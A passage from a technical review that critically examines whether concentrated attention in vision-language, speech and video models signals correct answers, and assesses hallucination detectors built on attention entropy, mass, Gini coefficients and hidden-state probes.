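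Some of the decline in mass occurs because each new word shares the same total attention with the image tokens. Suppose a head gives the image a mass of 0.30 and splits the other 0.70 evenly over 50 text tokens. Adding 100 text tokens with the same score as the first 50 lowers the image's mass to 0.30 / (0.30 + 3 × 0.70), or about 0.13. The image then contributes less to the head's output, but its tokens match the query as well as before, and the renormalised entropy doesn't change.

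*IKOD* (2025) measured the size of these differences in eight models, using 500 MSCOCO captions. Hallucinated objects appeared 4.8 to 21.8 percentage points later in the caption than real ones, depending on the model, and their average attention to the image was 0.1 to 9.7% lower. The largest reduction would lower an attention mass of 0.20 to only about 0.18, and the later position of hallucinated words may account for some or all of the drop in attention.

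Other studies disagree about whether real or hallucinated words receive more attention mass. Yang and colleagues found higher mass for real words in every layer of both their models. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) examined layers 20 to 27 of a 32-layer model, where attention to the image is strongest for object words, and found no systematic difference in mass between real and hallucinated objects. In its examples, attention also converged on specific regions for both a real chair and a hallucinated bowl. In *HALMES* (2026), hallucinated samples had lower mass in the early layers but higher mass in the middle and deep ones. If the sign of the difference changes with depth, the average over all layers can be higher for either real or hallucinated words.

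*AdaIAT* (2026) compared 22,015 real and 9,473 hallucinated object tokens and found that attention to the text written so far was typically 1.5 to 2.5 times as strong for the real ones. *HALMES* likewise found less attention to both the prompt and the generated text just before a hallucinated noun, along with more diffuse attention overall. These results on text are harder still to reconcile with a simple shift from the image to the language prior, because we might expect a model that relies too much on the preceding text to attend to it more.

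A plausible explanation from *AdaIAT* is that the generated text carries information about the image. When a model has written "a dog on a sofa", the vectors for these words already contain information that earlier steps took from the relevant image patches. A later word can therefore depend on the image through the text, even if it puts little attention mass on the image itself. So low mass doesn't show that a word is prior-driven, and attention to text can't be used to measure the prior.

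A model sometimes has to shift its attention between objects to describe how they are related. When describing where a cup is relative to a plate, for example, a model that attends only to the cup may get the relation wrong. *Attention at Rest Stays at Rest* (2026) compared 500 correct and 500 hallucinated descriptions of relations. For each description, it measured how much the distribution of image attention changed between every pair of output positions. Attention changed more in the correct descriptions and tended to stay on similar regions in the hallucinated ones.

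Averaging attention over a whole answer could reverse the expected result for entropy. If attention stays on the cup throughout the answer, the average is more concentrated than if attention moves on to the plate, even though the answer may be less reliable.

### High attention during a wrong answer

If too little attention to the image caused hallucinations, the attention mass on the image should be low at the layers where a wrong answer forms. Cao and colleagues tested this by taking the vector at the last position after each layer and converting it directly into word probabilities, as if that layer were the final one. This shows roughly which answer is most probable at each layer.

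In one case, LLaVA-1.5 had to say whether a cricket bat was under the batter's body. The correct answer was "No", but the model answered "Yes" with a probability of 0.58. "Yes" had already overtaken "No" in the middle layers. Attention mass was high in the early and middle layers and highest at the layer that produced the wrong answer.

Laplacian energy, which measures how rough the attention map is, followed a different pattern. It peaked at a middle layer, after which the probability of "Yes" rose steadily. It was lowest at a deeper layer, the only one where "No" briefly became more likely than "Yes" again.

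Cao and colleagues then looked at a larger set of wrong answers from a part of the MME benchmark that covers the existence, number, position and colour of objects. The layer with the highest mass favoured the correct answer in only 7.7% of these cases. The layer with the lowest energy did so in 43%, which they describe as recovering the correct response.

However, MME uses yes/no questions, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The comparison also includes only questions that the model got wrong, so a layer is correct whenever it disagrees with the final answer. A layer with no information about the image could easily do that in 43% of cases. A layer that always favoured "No" might do even better, if most of the mistakes were false "Yes" answers. To show that the low-energy layer has information that the final layer lacks, we'd also need to know how often it disagrees with correct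 final answers. If that also happened 43% of the time, the disagreement wouldn't help tell right answers from wrong ones.

The 7.7% figure is more informative because it means that in over 90% of the wrong answers, the layer that attended most to the image didn't favour the correct answer. So high attention to the image doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

The energy result also fits poorly with the hypothesis that concentrated attention is a good sign. The energy is 4.47 if a head puts all its attention on one patch away from the edge, but only 0.02 if it spreads the same total evenly over LLaVA-1.5's grid. High energy can therefore come from focus on one small spot as well as from scattered peaks, and Cao and colleagues link high energy to the formation of the wrong answer.

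They interpret high energy as fragmented attention and support this mathematically. If the total attention stays the same, splitting one compact region into *K* separate pieces multiplies the squared energy by roughly √*K*. They also prove that random disturbances raise the expected squared energy above that of an undisturbed map. But the undisturbed map in this proof has nearly even attention, so it is uninformative too. The proof explains why noisy maps are rough, but it doesn't show that a smooth map means the model has found the object.

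### Spikes in output entropy

Research on hallucination also uses "entropy" in another sense. Output entropy is the Shannon entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token. It describes how uncertain the model is about what to write, whereas attention entropy describes where a head draws information from. If "Yes" and "No" each have a probability of 0.5, output entropy is 0.69 nats. If one has 0.99 and the other 0.01, it is 0.06 nats.

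Attention can easily be concentrated when the output probabilities are not, or the reverse. A head may put all its attention on a small, blurred animal while the model gives "dog" and "fox" equal probability. If the question is whether it's raining, attention may be spread over the whole street while "Yes" is almost certain.

Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropogram-Guided Visual Realignment Decoding*, measured output entropy as Qwen3-VL-8B wrote out its reasoning on 2,000 questions from M³CoT, a set of multi-step questions. Entropy was lower throughout for wrong answers than for correct ones, so the model was, on average, more confident when it was wrong.

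They then analysed 763 responses with hallucinations and 465 correct ones. They marked the first hallucinated token in each hallucinated response and a random token in each correct one, and measured how much output entropy changed from the previous token. Entropy rose by an average of 0.245 at the start of a hallucination, about 20 times the average rise of 0.012 at the random positions.

This ratio is misleading, because the average change at a random position is bound to be close to zero. Over a response of *T* tokens, the rises and falls mostly cancel out:

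$$\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}(H_t - H_{t-1}) = \frac{H_T - H_1}{T-1}$$

If output entropy ends 1 nat lower than it began after 200 tokens, the average change per token is only −0.005 nats. Almost any kind of token that tends to follow a rise in entropy would show a change many times larger than that average. The start of a hallucination is also the start of a claim, where there are usually many ways to continue, while a random token may be a comma or the second half of a word, so the first token of a correct claim would be a fairer control.

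Measures of the whole response avoid this problem, but the differences are smaller. Sharp rises made up 10.1% of steps in hallucinated responses and 8.5% in correct ones. The longest stretch of low output entropy averaged 21.4 tokens in hallucinated responses and 17.6 in correct ones, but this could partly reflect length, since longer responses have more room for long stretches.

Deng and colleagues also describe attention becoming stronger but more diffuse around these spikes, but they base this on a handful of examples, which is little evidence about attention entropy in general. They do report averages for attention to the image, which started higher in correct responses but quickly dropped to a low level, while wrong responses kept attending more to the image in later stages. This is the opposite of what we'd expect if fading attention caused the errors. In a separate sample of 270 responses,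 the errors were concentrated in the first 20% of the text. The late hallucinations in the caption studies may therefore be specific to long descriptions rather than typical of vision-language models.

### From averages to single answers

Most of these studies report differences between group averages, often with very small p-values. A p-value depends on the number of words as well as on how far apart the groups are, so a tiny difference can be highly significant. For the Mann–Whitney test, which Deng and colleagues use, there is a direct link to AUROC. With groups of sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂ and few ties,

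$$z \approx \frac{\text{AUROC} - 0.5}{\sqrt{(n_1 + n_2 + 1)/(12\,n_1 n_2)}}$$

where *z* is the test statistic that determines the p-value. The jump in output entropy at the start of a hallucination had a p-value of 0.0004, which corresponds to a *z* of 3.54 and an AUROC of about 0.56. So although the average jump was 20 times as large, a randomly chosen hallucination would show a larger jump than a random position in a correct response only about 56% of the time. With as many words as in *AdaIAT*, an AUROC of just 0.512 would be enough for a p-value of 0.001.

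Even these p-values can overstate the evidence, because the Mann–Whitney test assumes independent observations and words from the same caption are not independent. They share a photo and much of their text, so a few unusual photos can produce many similar data points.

Even a large, reliable difference in attention between correct and hallucinated words wouldn't show that scattered attention causes hallucinations. When a model writes "bench" about a photo without one, its attention may be scattered because there is no bench to attend to, whatever led it to write the word. Its attention could also be scattered when it mistakes a low wall for a bench and attends to several parts of the scene, in which case the word is wrong but still grounded in the image.

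## Detectors built on attention entropy and sparsity

A hallucination detector only needs a score that separates wrong words or answers from correct ones, case by case. It doesn't have to explain why attention scatters. On images, detectors that use the concentration of attention do much better than chance, but scores that use only the attention mass do nearly as well. The best results come from trained classifiers, which don't rely on the rule that concentrated attention is a good sign.

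### Segment-level entropy

For each object word in a caption, Song and colleagues use a segmentation model to compute every head's segment-level entropy *S*, which is low when the head's attention to the image falls on few classes, such as "dog" or "sofa". They multiply the head's attention mass *M* by 1 − *S* and average the results over all heads in the middle layers:

$$R = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|\,H}\sum_{\ell\in\mathcal{L}}\sum_{h=1}^{H} M_{\ell,h}\,(1-S_{\ell,h})$$

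Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of middle layers (11 to 22 of 32 in the smaller LLaVA-1.5) and $H$ is the number of heads per layer. If the model splits a word into several tokens, the method averages their scores. The method involves no training on labelled hallucinations.

On captions for 1,000 MSCOCO photos, with labels from CHAIR, the score had an AUROC of 0.766 for the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model and 0.757 for the larger one. The best baseline, visual attention ratio (VAR), had AUROCs of 0.749 and 0.747.

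VAR is the attention mass summed over the middle layers, so the comparison comes close to showing how much entropy adds to mass. Entropy appears to add 0.017 for one model and 0.010 for the other. Some of this gain could come from other differences between the two scores, because Song and colleagues don't test the entropy or the mass in their formula separately. They also give no margin of error.

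The gain may be small because the two factors are multiplied, so the ranking mostly follows whichever one varies more in relative terms. If mass ranges from 0.10 to 0.20 across words while entropy ranges only from 0.50 to 0.55, the first factor can double but the second factor changes by at most 11%. Since mass tends to fall over a long caption, the score also partly reflects how late a word comes.

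Another problem is that the segmentation model already recognises many of the objects in the photo. A detector could check whether "dog" is among the classes that model found, without using attention. Segment-level entropy ignores the names of the classes, so it doesn't measure whether the attended class matches the word. Song and colleagues compare their score with six others from the vision-language model itself, but not with this lookup.

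### Gini coefficients in medical models

Acharya and colleagues' method, MAGIC, trains a classifier on Gini coefficients. They apply it to LLaVA-Med-7B and MedGemma-4B, two models that answer questions about medical images. For each attention head, they compute one coefficient for the whole answer's attention to the image and another for its attention to the question. LLaVA-Med has 1,024 heads, so each answer has 2,048 coefficients.

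A logistic regression then learns a weight *w* for each coefficient *G* and a constant *b*, and estimates the probability that the answer is hallucinated:

$$P(\text{hallucinated}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_i w_i G_i)}}$$

The researchers trained and tested the detector separately on questions about radiology (VQA-RAD), pathology (PathVQA) and endoscopy (Kvasir-VQA-x1). The table shows the AUROC for different sets of features. The last row is a baseline that compares how much attention the model's heads give to the image and to the text already written, regardless of where in the image the attention goes.

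| Features | LLaVA-Med: radiology | Pathology | Endoscopy | MedGemma: radiology | Pathology | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini, image and question separately | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Gini, image only | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Gini, question only | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Gini, whole attention matrix | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
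| Amount of attention to the image | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The full detector ranges from 0.69 to 0.89, compared with only 0.54 to 0.72 when image and question are not separated. Acharya and colleagues conclude that mixing the two hides the signal. But the whole matrix, as they define it, also includes the attention among image and question tokens. With hundreds of image tokens and a short answer, the answer's attention would make up only a small part of the matrix, and this alone could explain the poor result.

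The question-only row is the most surprising. Its coefficients contain no direct information about where the model attends in the image, yet they detect hallucinations almost as well as the image coefficients. This may be because the classifier learns to recognise the type of question. PathVQA, for example, mixes yes/no questions with open ones. If open questions lead to more errors and different attention patterns, a classifier can score well without measuring whether an answer is grounded.

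The differences in individual heads are modest. Acharya and colleagues report them as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two group means divided by the standard deviation. If both groups follow normal distributions with equal spread, *d* converts directly to AUROC:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{|d|}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the five image heads with the clearest differences, *d* was 0.56 to 0.73 in size in MedGemma and 0.27 to 0.39 in LLaVA-Med. This corresponds to an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.70 for a single MedGemma head and 0.58 to 0.61 for a LLaVA-Med head. These are also the best of many heads, so some of the differences are probably exaggerated.

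Only two of these ten heads, both in LLaVA-Med (*d* = 0.39 and 0.27), had more concentrated attention for hallucinated answers, contrary to the hypothesis.

Answer length could also affect the coefficients. Each coefficient covers all the words of an answer, so it also reflects differences in attention mass between words, and mass usually falls as an answer grows. Suppose a head always spreads its image attention evenly over a tenth of the patches, while its mass falls steadily from 0.40 at the first word to 0.20 at the tenth. The coefficient is 0.901 if the answer stops after two words and 0.912 if it has ten. This difference of 0.011 is within the range of differences between hallucinated and other answers in LLaVA-Med's image heads, 0.008 to 0.016.

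Longer answers also have more room for mistakes, so length could make hallucinated answers look more concentrated. That would fit the two reversed heads and the question heads, since all ten question heads that Acharya and colleagues list had higher coefficients for hallucinated answers, but it would not explain the eight image heads that go the other way. A classifier can still use both patterns, and a baseline using only answer length would show how much of the AUROC comes from length.

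Another weakness is that the labels come from GREEN, an automatic score designed for radiology reports. Any answer that scores below the maximum of 1 is labeled hallucinated, so an incomplete answer might get this label even if everything in it is true. Most of LLaVA-Med's answers to the endoscopy questions seem to have received it. The detector may therefore be finding imperfect answers in general, not just those with invented findings.

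### The dispersion detector

*Beyond the Global Scores* handles scattered attention differently, by trying to filter out attention sinks. For each object word, the method averages the attention maps of all heads in a layer and keeps the 10% of patches with the most attention. It groups patches that touch, including at the corners, and discards groups below a minimum size. This removes isolated sinks, though it could also remove a small object. The method then adds up the attention weights in the remaining groups to get *m*.

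The method then renormalises the weights of the other 90% of patches and computes their entropy, divided by the logarithm of the total number of patches. With *Ĥ* for this background entropy, the result is

$$\text{dispersion} = (1-m)\,\hat H$$

Low dispersion is meant to indicate compact attention, but it also depends on attention mass because *m* uses the original weights. Suppose a head average has a mass of 0.40, half of which falls in the remaining groups, and a background entropy of 0.95. Its dispersion is 0.80 × 0.95, or 0.76. Dividing all the weights by four raises the dispersion to 0.90 without changing the shape of the map.

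The second feature comes from the model's hidden layers. In each layer, the method measures the cosine similarity between the vector for the object word and the vector for each image token, then averages the highest 5%. The idea is that if the image contains a dog, the vector for "dog" should resemble the vectors for some of the image tokens. A classifier receives both numbers for every layer.

Dispersion alone gave an AUROC of 0.86 for LLaVA-1.5, 0.93 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.90 for InternVL-2.5. Adding the similarity raised these to 0.92, 0.95 and 0.94. The similarity can help when attention is compact but the attended region does not match the word.

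Dispersion in any one part of the network was much less informative. In LLaVA-1.5, the AUROC was 0.86 with all layers, but 0.72 with only layers 6 to 12 and 0.65 with only the last layers. The classifier therefore seems to depend on how dispersion changes from layer to layer, not just on how dispersed attention is overall.

The supplement to *Beyond the Global Scores* also adds dispersion to a classifier that already has the attention mass. Together with the results for segment-level entropy, this gives a fairly direct answer to how much the spread of attention adds:

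| Source | Model | AUROC with mass | AUROC with mass and spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.749 | 0.766 |
| Song and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.747 | 0.757 |
| *Beyond the Global Scores* | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.851 | 0.890 |
| *Beyond the Global Scores* | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.879 | 0.891 |
| *Beyond the Global Scores* | InternVL-2.5-8B | 0.862 | 0.880 |

The gains are consistent but small, between 0.01 and 0.04. Even these gains may overstate what the shape of the attention map contributes, because dispersion contains some information about mass.

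The abstract of *Beyond the Global Scores* advertises a detection accuracy of up to 90%. The matching figure in the results is an F1 score of 0.90, for InternVL-2.5. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged words that really belong to the class the detector is looking for) with recall (the share of words in that class that it flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

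Unlike AUROC, F1 depends strongly on how common the class being detected is. A detector that flags every word has an F1 of 0.67 if half the words are hallucinated, but only 0.33 if a fifth are. One baseline for InternVL-2.5 had a recall of 0.96, a precision of 0.66 and an AUROC of 0.72, which is plausible only if about half or more of the test words belonged to the class being detected. Hallucinations are much rarer in ordinary captions, so either the test set was balanced or the scores were computed with real objects as the class to detect.

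If half the objects were hallucinated, the detector's precision of 0.88 and recall of 0.91 would mean it wrongly flags about 12% of real objects. In captions where a fifth of the objects are hallucinated, the same detector would have a precision of about 0.65, so about one warning in three would be false.

LLaVA-1.5 rarely hallucinated on POPE. It gave 3,339 correct answers and 217 hallucinated ones, so a detector that never raised a warning would be 94% accurate. The trained detector had an AUROC of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.41. If its precision and recall were equal, it would catch 89 of the 217 errors and raise 128 false alarms. A detector based on attention mass did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.37, even though similar detectors work reasonably well on captions.

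The caption labels also have problems. They come from GPT-4o, which was instructed to list objects that appear in the model's description but not in the MSCOCO labels or in people's captions. In an example from the instructions, the MSCOCO labels cover a bowl, broccoli and a carrot, and GPT-4o is supposed to mark "meat" as hallucinated. But meat isn't one of MSCOCO's 80 object categories, so meat that was really in the image would also be marked as hallucinated if nobody mentioned it in a caption.

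### What training adds

The segment-level score applies one fixed formula, while the other two detectors learn from labelled examples. In *VADE*, Prabhakaran, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) compared both approaches on the same data. None of their detectors uses attention entropy, but the comparison shows how much training matters. They ran four vision-language models on M-HalDetect, a collection of image descriptions in which experts had marked the false passages. The models processed these existing descriptions instead of writing their own.

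Their own detector, VADE, receives the attention scores for every earlier token from every head, before the softmax, and passes the whole sequence to a small transformer. They also tested hidden-state probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. To measure performance, they used the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), for which chance level is the share of false passages, not 0.5. They trained the classifiers on M-HalDetect and then also tested them on a second collection, ViGoR:

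| Method | M-HalDetect | ViGoR |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Average attention to the image, no training | 0.27–0.33 | 0.33–0.36 |
| Hidden-state probes | 0.61–0.70 | 0.42–0.54 |
| Classifier on each head's attention to the image | 0.68–0.75 | 0.58–0.66 |
| VADE | 0.74–0.85 | 0.67–0.73 |

The untrained average was only slightly better than chance. A classifier that could weight each head separately had more than twice the untrained average's PR-AUC on M-HalDetect. The attention classifiers also lost less performance on ViGoR than the probes did, but this is an easy test of transfer because both datasets use MSCOCO photos. They may share some photos, since ViGoR draws from the 2017 training set, which includes most of the 2014 validation set used for M-HalDetect.

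Training helps partly because many weak signals can add up. If *k* heads each separate the groups by *d* and are otherwise independent, the best combination separates them by *d*√*k*. One head with a *d* of 0.36 has an AUROC of 0.60, but ten such heads together would reach 0.79. Real heads are correlated, so the gain is smaller. Training also keeps heads with opposite signs from cancelling out. In LLaVA-Med, for example, averaging the Gini coefficients would lose information that a classifier can keep by weighting some heads positively and others negatively.

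A trained classifier can link concentrated attention in one head to errors and in another head to correct answers. This flexibility helps detection, but it means that a high AUROC shows only that attention patterns contain information about errors, which is a weaker claim than the hypothesis that concentrated attention marks a reliable answer.

Classifiers can also learn accidental features of their training data. The detector in *HALMES* uses attention from the words before an object noun to predict whether the noun will be hallucinated. Its features include attention mass and the entropy over all earlier tokens, including text. Because text after a hallucination may already be unreliable, the researchers removed from the training data every correct noun that came after the first hallucinated one in a description. As a result, in any description with a hallucination, all the remaining correct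 nouns come before the hallucinated ones, and the classifier could learn to detect late words instead of hallucinations.

### Audio and video

Most evidence on these detectors comes from images. The closest equivalent for audio is a study by Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov (2026), *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps*. They tested two models that turn recordings into text, Qwen-2-Audio and Voxtral-3B. For each head, they computed the entropy of the renormalised attention over audio tokens and averaged it over the transcript. They also measured the attention to audio relative to the text already written, the similarity of audio attention from one step to the next, and the entropy of attention to the text input. They combined all four measures in a logistic regression.

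On recordings of parliamentary speeches, about 3% of which led to hallucinated transcripts, the detector's PR-AUC was 0.58 for Qwen-2-Audio and 0.69 for Voxtral. The best baselines, which used the models' output uncertainty, scored 0.49 and 0.44. Relative attention to the audio alone scored 0.56 and 0.67. As with images, most of the detector's performance came from the amount of attention, and entropy and the other measures together added only 0.02.

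Concentrated attention can also be a bad sign in speech transcription. In a correct transcription, a head's attention may move steadily through the recording as the model generates text. In an example from Voxtral, a head's attention instead collapsed onto the first moments of the audio during a hallucination. Its entropy could then be low at each step even though its attention no longer followed the speech.

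The detectors transferred poorly to other data. On phone conversations, those for Qwen-2-Audio flagged 67 to 79% of transcripts, although only about 21% contained hallucinations. When Waldendorf and colleagues applied detectors trained on transcription to speech translation, the PR-AUC fell to 0.15 for one model and 0.08 for the other, close to the chance level of 0.05. Training on translation raised the PR-AUC to 0.44 for both models.

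The entropy features were especially task-specific. In Qwen-2-Audio, only five of the 50 heads whose audio entropy was most useful for transcription were also in the top 50 for translation. In Voxtral, only four were, and two or three would be expected by chance in each model. Some heads may be interchangeable, which would lower the overlap, but the result gives little support to the idea that the entropy of particular heads indicates reliability across tasks. The labels were also incomplete, since the automatic rule found only 44% of the hallucinations that people had marked in a sample.

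Sun, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *From Attention to Semantics*, studied descriptions of everyday sounds. In Audio Flamingo 3, real and hallucinated sounds received similar attention mass. For example, when the model mentioned real running water and a goat that wasn't in the recording, its attention converged on specific moments for both. The researchers therefore interpreted the attended audio tokens by finding text with similar internal vectors. If this text didn't match the sound the model had named, they counted the sound as hallucinated.

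On one of their two datasets, this method had a PR-AUC of 0.50 to 0.79 across three audio models, compared with 0.35 to 0.47 for a score based on attention alone. They didn't test the entropy of attention over the audio tokens, but it wouldn't distinguish the water from the goat if attention was equally focused for both.

In video, *SmartSight* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses entropy in the opposite way, treating low entropy as a sign of hallucination because the model may be relying on one frame and ignoring the rest. It measures how much attention each frame receives over an answer, computes the entropy over frames, and adds the entropy over longer segments of similar frames.

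One study didn't report an AUROC, but it had a model write ten answers to each question and chose the one with the highest entropy. Unlike in most image studies, differences in difficulty between videos can't explain the result, because all ten answers concern the same video. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, choosing an answer at random gave 51.8% accuracy on Video-MME, a general test of video understanding. Choosing by entropy over frames gave 55.2%, and using both kinds of entropy gave 56.3%. The improvement over ordinary use was small, at 1.5 points, since always writing the most probable next word gave 54.8% without any selection.

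The method also improved the F1 score for video descriptions in three models. Compared with ordinary use, recall rose in all three while precision fell slightly. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for instance, recall rose from 35.6% to 38.5% and precision fell from 75.0% to 73.8%. The chosen descriptions covered more of what was in the videos, but a slightly smaller share of what they mentioned was correct. This makes sense if descriptions that cover more events draw on more frames, which would raise the entropy whether or not every detail is right.

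*Relaxing Anchor-Frame Dominance for Mitigating Hallucinations in Video Large Language Models* (2026) found that video models tend to concentrate their attention on one frame largely regardless of the content, and attributed this to the model's structure or the frame's position. This concentration would lower the entropy much as an attention sink does in a single image.

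## A test across three model families that found almost no link with correctness

Mann and colleagues tested whether concentrated attention by itself indicates a correct answer in three families of vision-language models, and found almost no link with correctness. They call their tests the VLM Reliability Probe. None of the image detectors above tests this, because each one either learns from labelled errors or combines the spread of attention with its amount. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) is a second paper describing the same tests. The two papers share their data and most of their numbers, so they count as one study.

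### Design and main result

The researchers ran LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B (from Google) and Qwen2-VL-7B (from Alibaba) on 3,090 questions. Of these, 1,000 came from the adversarial version of POPE, 90 were open-ended questions from LLaVA-Bench, and 2,000 were their own, half about counting and half about where objects are relative to each other.

For each layer, they averaged the attention over all heads and answer tokens, then computed its entropy and counted the separate regions it covered. They compared both measures with correctness using the point-biserial correlation, which is the ordinary correlation when one of the two variables can only be 0 or 1:

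$$r = \frac{m_1 - m_0}{s}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

Here *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the average entropy (or region count) for correct and incorrect answers, *s* is the standard deviation over all answers, and *p* is the share of correct answers. If more concentrated attention is a sign of a correct answer, *r* should be clearly negative for both measures.

The correlation with correctness (*r*) was −0.012 for entropy (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.024) and 0.001 for the region count (−0.034 to 0.036). Even an *r* of −0.047, the most favourable end of the entropy interval, would be a tiny effect. If two thirds of the answers are right, the average entropies of right and wrong answers would differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, giving an AUROC of about 0.53. Grouping the attended patches by a different method changed the correlations by at most 0.011.

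The attention measures were just as uninformative on POPE alone as on the pooled data, with AUROCs of 0.503 for LLaVA, 0.505 for PaliGemma and 0.501 for Qwen2-VL, so pooling can't fully explain the near-zero correlation. It could still contribute, because opposite correlations in different tasks can cancel out. A single region of attention is a good sign for a question about one dog, but we'd want three regions for a photo of three baseball players. In one example, LLaVA's attention did form three regions on such a photo, but the model still answered "Four" with a probability of 0.92.

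### Other features of attention

Mann and colleagues also tried three ways to make attention a better predictor of correctness. First, they kept only the heads that contributed most to the output. The best *R*² (the square of the correlation) was 0.008 for LLaVA, 0.007 for Qwen2-VL and 0.080 for PaliGemma.

They count all three as failures, but a squared correlation of 0.080 means a correlation of 0.28, positive or negative. Since PaliGemma got 78.6% of its answers right, this would be an AUROC of about 0.69, compared with about 0.55 for the other two models. The 0.080 is a maximum, so selection has probably inflated it, and a squared correlation doesn't show whether focused or scattered attention went with right answers. Even so, it suggests that averaging over all heads may have hidden a link with correctness in PaliGemma.

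They then trained a classifier on 11 features of the attention maps. It predicted correctness with 53% accuracy for LLaVA, 55% for PaliGemma and 52% for Qwen2-VL, which they describe as near chance. These accuracies are near chance only if right and wrong answers were equally common in the test data. Otherwise, always predicting "right" for PaliGemma would be 78.6% accurate.

Finally, they gave a larger neural network LLaVA's full attention map from every layer, averaged over heads, for a total of 32 × 576 = 18,432 numbers per answer. This probe had an AUROC of 0.725 on POPE, so attention does contain information about correctness, even after averaging. But the network received the position and amount of attention as well as its spread, so it may have learned, for example, that answers are less reliable when attention falls near the edge of the photo.

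The 0.725 is also imprecise because the test set had only 200 POPE questions, a fifth of the data. If 40 of those answers were wrong, the standard error would be about 0.05. More training data might raise the score, since the network's first layer alone has almost 19 million weights and was trained on only 800 questions.

### Hidden-state probes and repeated answers

The researchers compared attention with several other signals on the same POPE questions. Output confidence is the probability the model assigns to its answer. The hidden-state probe reads the model's internal vector at one layer, which the researchers chose using separate validation data. For the last row, they had each model answer every question ten times with some randomness and measured how often the answers agreed.

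| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention entropy and region count | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Output entropy | 0.502 | 0.521 | 0.508 |
| Output confidence | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |
| Agreement over ten samples | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |

The hidden-state probe predicted correctness by far the best for LLaVA and Qwen2-VL. An AUROC of 0.956 is remarkably high for yes/no questions, because identifying a wrong answer also identifies the right one. If its scores followed bell curves, a probe with that AUROC could catch about 89% of wrong answers while flagging 11% of right ones. For a model that was 80% accurate, reversing every flagged answer would then raise accuracy to about 89%.

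One explanation is that the model represents the right answer internally but fails to use it. Another is that the probe learned peculiarities of the dataset. POPE asks six questions about each photo and often asks about the same common objects, so unless the researchers kept all the questions about a photo in the same split, the probe could have benefited from training on photos that were also in the test data. Testing the probe on new data would be better, and such probes transferred poorly in Prabhakaran and colleagues' comparison.

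The comparison with attention entropy is also uneven, because only the hidden-state probe learned from labels. The trained attention probe, at 0.725, is a fairer comparison. Hidden states still do clearly better for LLaVA, but by a much smaller margin than they do against attention entropy, at 0.503.

Agreement between samples needs no training and did well in all three models, but it takes ten times the compute. Its correlation with correctness over the pooled questions was 0.429, and when all ten answers agreed, 90.8% were right. Agreement doesn't show that an answer is grounded, though, because a model that answers "Yes" to everything would also give ten matching answers.

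The gap between agreement and output confidence is puzzling. If a model answers with a single word and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8, most of its ten samples will be "Yes". Agreement is then a rough estimate of the output probability and can hardly predict correctness much better. The gap would make sense if the models wrote out their reasoning first, because the reasoning could differ between samples. But averaging attention over all the answer tokens would then include many words that have little to do with the final "Yes" or "No". If the answers were single words, there may be a mistake in the confidence scores, and the near-chance results for attention should be rechecked too.

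Output confidence did much better on two other sets of questions: VQAv2, which covers everyday scenes, and TextVQA, which requires reading text in photos. It beat the hidden-state probe in three of the six comparisons:

| Model | VQAv2: confidence | VQAv2: probe | TextVQA: confidence | TextVQA: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.559 | 0.745 | 0.563 | 0.721 |
| PaliGemma | 0.892 | 0.795 | 0.859 | 0.806 |
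| Qwen2-VL | 0.892 | 0.778 | 0.774 | 0.852 |

Hidden states aren't always the best source of information about reliability, and it may be better to combine them with output probabilities. *HARMONY* (Mushtaq, 2025) trains a single estimator on both, on the grounds that each carries its own information.

### Is the attention map out of date?

Mann and colleagues propose that, at least in LLaVA, the attention map is out of date by the time the answer forms. Entropy drops by about 2.5 at layer 2, stays nearly flat for 28 layers and rises by about 1 at the last layer. The image token vectors also change little from layer 5 to layer 28, then change sharply in the last three layers.

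To see when the answer forms, the researchers read word scores at each layer, much as Cao and colleagues did. They computed the "truth margin", the correct word's score minus that of the highest-scoring wrong word. Computing it requires the correct answer, so it can't serve as a detector. In LLaVA, the margin was largest at the last layer, and the small networks that follow attention in each layer contributed most of its growth. On this account, attention picks out the dog early, and whether the model answers correctly depends on later processing that the attention map doesn't show.

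This explanation fits only one of the three models. Qwen2-VL's attention sharpens again at layers 17 and 25 of 28, and PaliGemma's entropy declines steadily. If an outdated map caused the poor results, attention should predict correctness better in these two models, but the AUROC is about 0.50 in all three.

The attention map can also change while entropy stays flat, for example when a head's attention moves from the sofa to the dog. Every layer computes its own weights afresh. In LLaVA, the two heads that Kang and colleagues found best at locating objects are in the 14th layer, in the middle of the supposedly inactive stretch. The sudden drop at layer 2 might come from attention sinks.

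The change in the image tokens at the last layer is also weak evidence. No later attention step can carry information from those tokens to the answer, so this change can't affect the output.

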